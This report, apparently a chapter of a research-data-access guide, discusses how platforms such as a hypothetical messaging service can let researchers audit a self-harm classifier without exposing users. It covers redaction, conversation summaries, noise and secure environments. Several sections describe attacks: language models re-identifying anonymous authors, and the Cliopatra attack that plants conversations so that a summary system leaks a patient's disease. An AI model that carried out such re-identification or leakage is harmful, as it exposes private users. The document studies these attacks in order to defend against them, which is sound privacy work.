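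Everyone in these tests with known answers had put their identity online, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most anonymous users would be harder to find. Occupation also matters. In Wen and Li's test, the models confidently and correctly named professors 51% of the time on average, but actors only 6%, probably because a research topic and an employer point to one person, while a film has a large cast. A hospital nurse may leave few traces online for a stranger to find, but colleagues wouldn't need those traces to recognize the nurse.

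The amount of text matters even more for Pigeon. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of film fans on Reddit into two sets and tried to match each user's posts across them. With 90% of their matches correct, they matched 3% of the users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more. A single message under its own code is therefore much safer than a year of messages under one code, and the risk from a long chatbot conversation is closer to that of the year of messages.

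Researchers who want a language model to help sort Pigeon's messages should keep it off the internet, which reduces the risk that it will identify people but does not remove it. In Wen and Li's test, three freely downloadable models named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, from what they had learned in training.

### What automated redaction misses

Redaction tools look for categories such as names, places and email addresses, and miss much of what falls outside them. Even within those categories, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Presidio often overlooked details with unusual formatting. In the three messages from Ines, a tool would probably mask "Westhaven" and perhaps the date, but leave the references to the nurse, the flood and the ward.

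Wen and Li compared several treatments on 143 of their interviews. At least one model had identified each of these before any redaction, so the rates are higher than for the full set. They are averages over 12 set-ups, some of them weak:

| Treatment | Characters changed | Authors identified | Cost to a dialect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | None |
| Mask named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | Place names disappear from idioms |
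| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | The dialect itself may disappear |
| Delete phrases that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | Context that explains a message may disappear |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | Readers may misjudge a message because of an invented fact |

After masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. False details prevented identification better on average, but some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Wen and Li also tried instructing the models to protect privacy, which cut the average identification rate to 21.6%, but this offers little protection against someone who can leave the instruction out.

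These results do not show that redaction always fails. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of anonymised court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved. That finding may not apply to Pigeon, because court decisions follow a standard form and people on Pigeon can write about anything.

The dialect is especially hard to protect because it is part of an author's style, and language models are good at recognising style and other faint traces of authorship. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test in which researchers and language models picked the author of an anonymised scientific text from a list of experts in the same field. The researchers' first choice was right 11% of the time, and the models' 42%. Rewriting can help. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*,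 had a model rewrite news articles so that the author was harder to recognise while the meaning stayed the same. But researchers in the dialect study also need the original wording, because they want to know how the classifier reacts to it.

Masking place names causes a different problem, because it can hide the errors researchers are looking for. Suppose speakers around Westhaven say "bury me in Saltmere" about anything very funny, after a village with a famous cemetery. If a tool masks the village, the reader sees "bury me in" followed by a gap. Many readers would take that for a statement about death and decide that Pigeon was right to flag it. If this happened with 60 of the 150 false positives among dialect messages, the measured rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.09%, and it would appear to be less than twice the rate for other users instead of three times.

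None of these experiments tested a dialect. A tool built for the standard language might miss a name in dialect spelling, or mistake an unfamiliar dialect word for a surname and delete it. Pigeon can avoid most of this damage by letting fluent readers judge the original messages in a controlled workspace and redacting only the material that leaves it. If the readers must work with redacted text, a second group should judge a small sample of the originals so that the researchers can report how many verdicts the redaction changed.

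### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

Redaction has already led to a dispute in court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In late 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. A second group of plaintiffs was to receive the same conversations.

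In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI offered to search for those and hand over only the results. Its December objection also cites Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy*, a well-known law article on why anonymisation fails. The privacy concern is serious. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, this sample would contain about 10,000 such messages even if each conversation had only one message.

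The publishers' argument for getting the whole sample resembles the argument for letting researchers read unflagged posts. A search finds only text that matches its terms, so it could miss articles that ChatGPT had partly reworded, and OpenAI would have chosen the terms. To calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, the publishers also need to know how many conversations contain no reproduced articles.

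Wang rejected the search proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he thought Wang had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations. Stein reviewed her decision for clear mistakes, so his ruling does not establish that de-identified conversations are safe.

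The safeguards include de-identification and limits on what the publishers can do with the data. OpenAI said they could search the conversations but copy or print only what was directly relevant, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

The publishers then complained that OpenAI had removed too much. Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* describes filings that allege billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the conversations harder to search. A tool that masks every name hides reporters' bylines along with the names of users' relatives, and here the bylines were evidence. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, they call the redacted conversations "unusable" and allege that OpenAI deleted billions of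 others and replaced millions of those they had requested. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on any of the 20 million conversations.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop the reproduction of copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By early November the publishers were waiting for the court to rule whether it could decide the case without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

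Researchers should be careful about citing this case as a precedent. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand evidence that bears on its claims, and the publishers are using the conversations to try to win money from OpenAI. Researchers who apply under the DSA must be independent of commercial interests and study a risk to the public. They would also struggle to justify requesting 20 million conversations for a question that a few thousand messages can answer. But the case does weaken the objection that preparing conversations for outsiders is impossible, because OpenAI prepared 20 million.

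### Did users agree to this?

Chatbot users probably do not expect a researcher to read their conversations, and few have meaningfully agreed to it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users object to reviewers at outside companies reading conversations without consent.

Companies and courts often answer by citing the terms of service. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument in another case that a user had accepted terms that let the company disclose prompts to third parties. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that when OpenAI objected to an earlier order to keep deleted chats, Stein suggested that its user agreement allowed this for legal proceedings. Such terms may settle the legal question, but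 they are poor evidence of what users expected.

People who explicitly consent to the release of their data may still expect anonymity. Anthropic's interviewees had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and the company told Li that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer's script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li argues that they could reasonably have expected anonymity. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own skills. Those colleagues, like other people mentioned in chatbot conversations, had not consented to the release.

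The best reply is that research with safeguards helps the people whose words it uses. In the running example, Pigeon's classifier misses half of the dialect speakers who write about harming themselves. None of them can find this out alone, because each sees only their own messages. A study limited to volunteers would leave out many of the people it most needs to include, as happened with the donated chatbot histories.

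This reply is convincing for a study like Pigeon's, where a few vetted people read a small sample to find a fault that harms the authors' own community. It is a much weaker justification for a public collection that anyone can download for any purpose. It is also weaker for Ines, who would bear the risk of exposure while other dialect speakers got most of the benefit. Pigeon could tell users about the study in advance and let them opt out. But as with donated histories, the people who matter most to the study might be the first to opt out, so Pigeon should at least report how many users in each group did so.

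## How well summaries and added noise protect users

Pigeon can keep the messages private and publish only findings about them. It could have a language model describe what large groups of messages have in common, or publish counts with random noise added. If the protection works, far more people could safely see these findings than could see the messages. But the findings have to be detailed enough to show that the classifier fails dialect speakers.

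### From conversations to summaries

An insights system uses language models to summarise large numbers of conversations without showing any single one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for Claude and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. If Pigeon ran a similar system on its messages, it would work as follows:

1. **Extract attributes.** A model reads each message and answers set questions about it, such as what the writer wants, leaving out names and other private details.
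2. **Cluster.** Software turns the answers to one question into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar answers.
3. **Drop small clusters.** The system discards any cluster with too few messages or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A second model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** Another model rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

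An analyst sees only the titles, descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues used the checking model to look for private information at three stages of processing 5,000 Claude conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the answers from step 1 and none of the final descriptions. The process costs an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations.

The result depends on how good the checking model is. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but the researchers had made the unsafe ones by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into ordinary descriptions. It may do worse on harmless-looking details that identify someone only in combination, like those that identified the nurse in the previous section. Tamkin and colleagues accept that no single layer is perfect and that they cannot easily give a mathematical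 guarantee. They rely on several layers not all failing at the same time.

### Could this find Pigeon's wrong flags?

Anthropic has used the system to look for errors in its safety classifiers. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flagging rate with Claude's score for how concerning the conversations were. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' weapons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

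Pigeon's researchers want the same kind of finding, but the method assumes the language model's output is correct. If the model also interprets "I died" literally, its output will match the classifier's and the method will miss the error. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may misread slang and sarcasm. Pigeon would first have to compare the model's output with fluent readers' judgments on a sample of dialect messages.

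For safety investigations, Anthropic also switches off two privacy layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. Pigeon could use that version to find faults internally, but it would need to restore both layers before publishing anything.

### What three outside groups could study

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outsiders used the system. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the company collected the data for the groups, which analysed it themselves. Anthropic then released the summaries and counts to the public.

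The Stanford group reports in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) that people led the work in 72% of conversations. When something went wrong between a user and Claude, the user tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. According to Anthropic, the Oxford group's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and METR's suggest that newer models save programmers more time. None of the groups studied a moderation classifier.

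The researchers never read a conversation and could not run the system themselves. They also could not keep rewording their questions after seeing the results, because each new set would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection described in the previous section, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because people use WildChat more casually. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly phrased question had spoiled them.

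Anthropic employees read every cluster description before sharing the data with the researchers. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, partly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic told the researchers why in each case. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but not block unwelcome findings.

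Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that descriptions often "assume the worst". A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, so if Pigeon asks "what sign of self-harm does this message contain?", it should allow the answer "none". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what a category contains.

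Predefined categories can also detect content too rare to form a cluster. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations at most. A model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000 would add two or three more, so an outsider who cannot read the flagged conversations has little reason to trust the figure.

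### The outside privacy test

Anthropic asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's results before publication. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, with the offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the link did not lead to a person or a small group.

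Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand, assumes a competent outsider who has the published results, full knowledge of the method, capable AI models and any public information. The attacker succeeds by linking a person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone, or exposing a small group or an organisation. Narrowing a cluster to a few people can be enough. Anthropic considers it worse to narrow a cluster to twenty people who want to end a relationship than to twenty people who like swimming.

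The testers worked on finished results, so they could not have changed them by talking to Claude while Anthropic was collecting the data. Anthropic considered such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would not know the sampling period or the researchers' questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample and pass human review.

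### CLIOPATRA and planted conversations

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested this attack on a local copy of the system. For each of 100 invented patients, the researchers mixed an invented medical conversation with 1,000 WildChat conversations, planted others designed to make the system reveal it, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. They also knew which models the system used and the minimum cluster size.

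| Models running the system | Patients for whom the attack named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which the system's instructions were not designed for. Anthropic's own models leaked much less often, but when an attacker did get an answer from them, it was reliable. Guessing every patient's disease from age, gender and symptom alone would have been right 22% of the time.

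The attack was less successful on larger data sets. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could name a disease for 26% of patients when the data set had 1,000 conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. The 2% was only two of the 100 patients, but both answers were right.

The automated privacy check rejected none of the 163 summaries from which Annamalai and colleagues had correctly extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible rating, often on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are common information. A human reviewer might have noticed these summaries, but the researchers also made a version of the attack whose summaries looked harmless. With Claude models, that version worked about as often as the original.

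When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee. They also argue that the pilot creates a new danger, because outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance and could plant conversations to suit it.

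The disagreement is mainly about scale. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot during the sampling period, and the company samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. An attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being included. An attacker targeting one person would probably fail, but one who planted conversations about many people might expose a few of them.

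A moderation audit loses much of this protection. If Pigeon ran the system only on the 1,000 messages its classifier had flagged for self-harm, every target would be in the data, and the data set would be as small as the one in the first test. Pigeon could reduce the danger by using only messages written before anyone outside the company knew about the study. The pilot groups began work in February and their conversations came from April and May, so anyone who knew the period in advance would have had time to act.

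### What a minimum group size hides

Clusters in a system like this must reach a minimum size, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial test. A minimum protects people only if it counts separate accounts rather than messages, because one person can write 50 messages. Even then, someone who controls many accounts can make a small group look large.

Readers can sometimes work out a number that the platform left out. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Similarly, if Pigeon reported 3,000 wrong flags in total and 2,994 outside one small dialect, readers could calculate that the dialect had six. To hide that number, Pigeon would have to withhold another one as well.

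A summary of a large group can still expose its members if all or nearly all of them share the sensitive fact. If a summary described 60 employees of one hospital asking about antidepressants, and the hospital had 65 employees, a minimum group size of 50 would give them little protection.

Raising the minimum also removes findings. In Pigeon's million messages, the classifier wrongly flagged 150 dialect messages and missed 25 cries for help in the dialect. A minimum of 50 would hide the missed messages but could show the wrongly flagged ones if the system put most of them in the same cluster. A minimum of 200 would hide both.

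### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy, which can protect the people in a classifier's training data, can also protect the people behind published findings. Imagine two versions of Pigeon's data that are identical except that one includes a record about Ines. A method is differentially private if any published result is almost as likely with one version as with the other. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

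Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here *M* is the method, *x* and *x*′ are the two versions of the data, and *E* is any set of possible results. Epsilon (ε) controls how far the probabilities may differ, and a smaller value gives more protection. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often zero or close to it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Ines is in a file of people flagged for self-harm. If delta is zero, the published results can raise that suspicion only so far:

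| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker wrote every other record in the data. It also covers anything people later calculate from the published results. Minimum group sizes and instructions to a language model provide neither guarantee.

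The guarantee does not hide facts about groups. If Pigeon reports that its classifier often misjudges a dialect, readers learn something about everyone who speaks it, including people who were not in the data.

### When noise hides the group the audit is about

To publish a count with differential privacy, a platform usually adds a random number drawn from a distribution centred on zero. Liu and colleagues use a form of Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. If each user can add at most *k* items to the count, then:

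standard deviation of the noise ≈ 1.4 × *k* / ε

With epsilon 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if each user contributes one message, and about 28 if each may contribute twenty, because it must then hide all twenty of one person's messages.

Suppose Pigeon counts 3,000 wrong flags in a month, six of them on messages in a dialect that few people speak. The published numbers would fall within these ranges about 95% of the time:

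| | True count | One item per user | Up to twenty items per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 3,000 | 2,997 to 3,003 | 2,940 to 3,060 |
| Small dialect | 6 | 3 to 9 | −54 to 66 |

The larger noise changes the total by at most 2% in this range, too little to matter. For the small dialect, more than a third of possible results would be below zero. If its speakers wrote 4,000 acceptable messages and the classifier treated everyone alike, it would wrongly flag about two messages on average, instead of six. Noise with a standard deviation of 28 makes it impossible to tell two from six, so the audit could not show that the classifier wrongly flags these speakers three times as often.

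Added noise would obscure the disparity less for the larger dialect in the earlier examples. Its 150 wrong flags would appear as a number between 90 and 210, which gives a false positive rate of 0.09% to 0.21%, still clearly above the 0.05% for everyone else.

Pigeon could help the small group by counting only one wrong flag per user, which would bring the noise back to 1.4. But if four people had written the six messages, the count would fall from six to four before Pigeon added any noise. Pigeon could also combine several months, although a longer period gives each person more chances to appear. If it raised epsilon to 10, the noise would shrink to a tenth, but users would lose much of their protection.

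Each additional table weakens privacy protection, because the epsilons add up when the same people appear in each one. If Pigeon wanted to release ten such tables with a total epsilon of 1, each could have only 0.1, and the noise on every count would be ten times as large as in a single table with an epsilon of 1. Researchers therefore have to decide early which few numbers they need most.

### Facebook's data on shared links

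Facebook tried this approach on a large scale in February 2020. It worked with Social Science One, an independent organisation that arranges academic access to company data, to release figures on the web links that people had seen and shared. infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available for Academic Research* (2020) describes more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. According to Facebook, the data included how often users had flagged a link as false news or hate speech.

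Facebook (2020) reported spending more than $11 million and assigning over 20 full-time employees to the URLs dataset release over two years. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* explains that Social Science One's leaders accepted differential privacy to satisfy Facebook's interpretation of privacy law. They also called on regulators to protect companies that share data for research, and to make such sharing compulsory.

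*Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) breaks its figures down by month, country, age and gender. Its differential privacy guarantee covers single actions, such as one person viewing one link, so heavy Facebook users have less protection overall than people who rarely use it. The codebook gives an epsilon of 0.45 for each type of action for 99% of users.

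The noise made ordinary statistical methods unreliable. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* warns that it can weaken or exaggerate a relationship, reverse its direction or give a false impression of certainty. Suppose a researcher uses the number of views in each age group to predict the number of hate speech flags. Noise in the views flattens the estimated slope:

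estimated slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

If the noise added to view counts has the same variance as the true counts, the estimated relationship between views and an outcome appears half as strong as it really is. A platform can publish the amount of noise without weakening the privacy protection, so a researcher can correct the estimate by doubling it, although this also doubles the uncertainty. Social Science One's *Analyzing Data From Facebook* told users they needed special methods for this reason.

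A more serious problem was missing data. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures did not match those in another Facebook report. By then, academics had used the data for well over a year. Corrections for noise could not fix this, because they rely on the original counts being complete. Before adding noise, Pigeon should have an independent reviewer compare its counts with the underlying records.

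### Conversation summaries with a guarantee

URANIA, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, combines summaries with differential privacy. It groups conversations into clusters with a differentially private method, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and then discards the small clusters. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it cannot reveal details that the keywords leave out, even if someone has hidden instructions in a conversation.

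Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics it found, using a simplified version of Clio as the standard:

| Total epsilon, all steps | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| About 17 | 72% |
| About 14 | 46% |
| About 8 | 27% |
| About 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even an epsilon of 5 is a loose limit by the standard of the earlier table. The remaining summaries were often vague. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while URANIA filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". In direct comparisons, a language model chose URANIA's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but it gave both systems very low scores when it graded them separately.

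The fixed list would be a problem for the dialect study, since a general list of about 200 keywords would be unlikely to include the idiom about dying. Pigeon's researchers could add the idiom without using any of the protected data, because they know it from fluent speakers.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on URANIA, which Kairouz had helped develop. With an epsilon of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attack's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% were right. Both epsilon values are far too high for a strong privacy guarantee, but the noise still helped in practice.

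Google has since used URANIA on real conversations with its chatbot Gemini. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images. They kept the total epsilon to 0.04 and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They could still describe more than 800 clusters, from restaurant menus to chemistry diagrams. But when they compared the wording of requests across categories, the noise made it "impossible to make precise comparative statements".

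Random sampling can help achieve such a low epsilon, because an attacker cannot tell whether the analysis included a particular conversation. For example, if each conversation has a one-in-100 chance of inclusion, an analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 on the sample has an epsilon of about 0.04 for the whole collection. Pigeon could sample its ordinary messages this way, but not a few hundred wrong flags, because a one-in-100 sample would include only a handful of them.

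Google's guarantee, like the original URANIA's, applies to each conversation separately. For a person with 50 conversations in the collection, the epsilon could be as high as 2. Liu and colleagues call protecting all of a user's conversations an open problem. This protection matters for self-harm because someone in distress may return to the subject repeatedly.

An audit also has to combine facts that these systems often report separately. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five insights methods with formal guarantees, notes that earlier work mostly examines one attribute at a time. Separate totals could show that 10% of Pigeon's messages are in the dialect and that 0.06% are wrongly flagged, but not that a quarter of the wrong flags fall on dialect speakers. Pigeon would have to count wrongly flagged dialect messages directly, and noise distorts that smaller count most.

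## Choosing the form of access

Neither summaries nor noisy counts can establish whether a flagged message was a joke, so someone outside Pigeon has to read some of the messages. The risk to the authors depends on where that person reads them and what they can take away. There are six main forms of access:

| Form | Protects against | Does not protect against | Main cost | Who can check the result |
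|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Exposure of whatever the platform removed beforehand | Re-identification by anyone, at any later date | Preparing the file | Anyone |
| Programming interface | Bulk copying, if the platform limits requests | Someone combining many answers, or the platform closing the interface | Running the service | Others with access, as long as the data stay the same |
| Transfer under contract | Uses that the contract forbids, if penalties deter them | Theft and careless copying | Legal work and the university's security | Researchers who sign a similar contract |
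| Secure processing environment | Researchers copying records | What readers remember, and results that reveal too much | Staff, computing and the review of results | Other approved researchers, if the operator keeps the data |
| Remote queries | Researchers seeing individual records | Answers that reveal too much, and faulty data that nobody outside can inspect | Setting up the software and reviewing the code | Anyone whom the platform lets run the same code |
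| Auditor who reports only conclusions | Exposure outside the audit firm | Weak tests and mistakes by the auditor | The auditor's fee | Regulators, but hardly anyone else |

### Who controls the data afterwards

Anyone can check a public file by repeating the calculations, but Pigeon can never take it back. Permanent release would be acceptable for the researchers' invented test sentences and their scores, but not for the three messages from Ines, the nurse.

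A programming interface lets a researcher's software request data from the platform's servers. Pigeon could use one to stop supplying messages that users have deleted. This protects people who change their minds, but a second team running the same search a month later would get different data. Platforms can also withdraw the interface entirely. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X ended free academic access to its interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024.

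A transfer under contract gives the university its own copy of the data. The contract can forbid re-identification and set a deletion date, but it doesn't bind someone who steals a researcher's laptop. Stopping a project is also harder after a transfer. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, notes that researchers can lose their access at any time. In a secure environment, the operator only has to close their accounts, but after a transfer someone has to make sure that every copy is deleted.

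When an auditor reports only conclusions, the fewest people see users' data, but outsiders have to take the conclusions on trust. Scott and Jahangir found the DSA reports so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. Someone who uses the tool to find what an auditor wrote about a classifier still cannot retrieve the messages the auditor looked at.

In meetings, some platforms have proposed going further and testing researchers' hypotheses themselves, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025). Pierri and colleagues are wary of this because of an earlier collaboration between Meta and some two dozen prominent academics. An independent study found that the resulting research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary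 changes to the algorithms around the 2020 US election. Pigeon could cause the same problem by raising its threshold for the month of the study.

### The EU procedure, step by step

Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050, the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, rather than Pigeon or the university, makes the final choice between these forms for vetted researchers.

**The catalogue (Article 6).** Pigeon might use its catalogue to propose a secure environment for hidden messages and a simple download for monthly totals. These suggestions do not bind the coordinator. Since recital 13 lists content-moderation data, changelogs and archives of moderated content, Pigeon would struggle to argue that its classifier's records are off limits. But the catalogues are not much help yet, so applicants have to guess what a platform holds. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital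 Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who considered the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

In the application (Article 8), the researchers show that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They describe the data they want, why they need them and for how long, and explain the risks and how they would prevent them. If the data are available elsewhere, they have to justify asking the platform. This is easy for hidden messages, which only the platform has. The Center for User Rights, a German digital-rights project, advises applicants to explain who needs which data in terms a non-specialist can follow, and to attach a diagram if the data will pass through several organisations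 or systems.

Under Article 7, the coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the platform a request or tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that office only gives a first assessment. Most of the largest platforms are established in Ireland, where the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán is the coordinator. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator because the regulator expects so many applications.

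Under Article 9, the coordinator chooses the form of access by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the proposed safeguards against what the research needs. It also considers the platform's trade secrets and security. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (Van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that researchers can suggest a form of access but have no formal role in the final choice. The application is therefore where they can explain why they need a particular form, for example because redacted text would ruin a study of dialect.

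**The request and its overview (Articles 10 and 11).** The coordinator sends Pigeon a reasoned request that states when access begins and ends and what conditions apply. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the topic, the platform, the data and the form of access. Users can learn from it that a study of Pigeon messages is planned, but not whether the study includes their own. To rule out planted messages, the researchers should ask for data from a period that ended before the overview was published.

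Under Article 15, Pigeon cannot add its own conditions once access begins. It cannot ban standard analysis software or set an early deletion date that would hinder the research unless the request specifies these restrictions. It must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

### What a secure environment has to do

A secure processing environment may be a locked room or a remote desktop. If the coordinator decides that a study needs one, Article 9(5) requires documents showing that its operator does five things:

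1. It sets access conditions that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing data without permission.
2. It gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the data in the request.
3. It keeps logs that identify users for as long as an audit of their work might need them.
4. It provides enough computing power for the project.
5. It monitors whether these measures work.

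If a message leaked, the logs would show who had opened it, but they would not prevent a reader from remembering it or photographing the screen. The fourth requirement protects the researchers, because a platform could otherwise obstruct a study by offering a machine too slow to run it. Pigeon's researchers would need a fairly powerful machine if they wanted to sort messages with a language model offline.

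The regulation allows either the platform or a third party to run the environment. If Pigeon runs it, no further organisation receives the messages, but Pigeon can watch the researchers at work. Using an outside operator, such as a university data archive, avoids this but requires another copy of the messages.

Older versions of this approach made results difficult to verify. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes facilities that researchers had to travel to, and "clean rooms" that deleted all data and code after a fixed period. OpenMined promotes a rival method, remote queries, but the criticism is sound, because a second team cannot repeat an analysis after the operator has deleted the data and code.

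### Checking results before they leave

Researchers in a secure environment submit each table or chart to a checker before they can download it. The checker looks for anything that would reveal something about a person. Article 9(5) does not mention this output checking by name, but an operator can hardly prevent the unauthorised removal of data without it.

Suppose the researchers want to show where Pigeon's self-harm classifier wrongly flags the dialect:

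| Area | Flagged dialect messages | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westhaven | 97 | 86 | 11 |
| Northmoor | 75 | 64 | 11 |
| Saltmere | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 175 | 150 | 25 |

Saltmere is a village. A neighbour who noticed that Pigeon had hidden somebody's message there would learn from this table that the message really was about self-harm, because all three were. Deleting the Saltmere row would not help, since anyone could subtract the other two rows from the total. The checker could instead ask the researchers to merge two areas:

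| Area | Flagged dialect messages | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westhaven | 97 | 86 | 11 |
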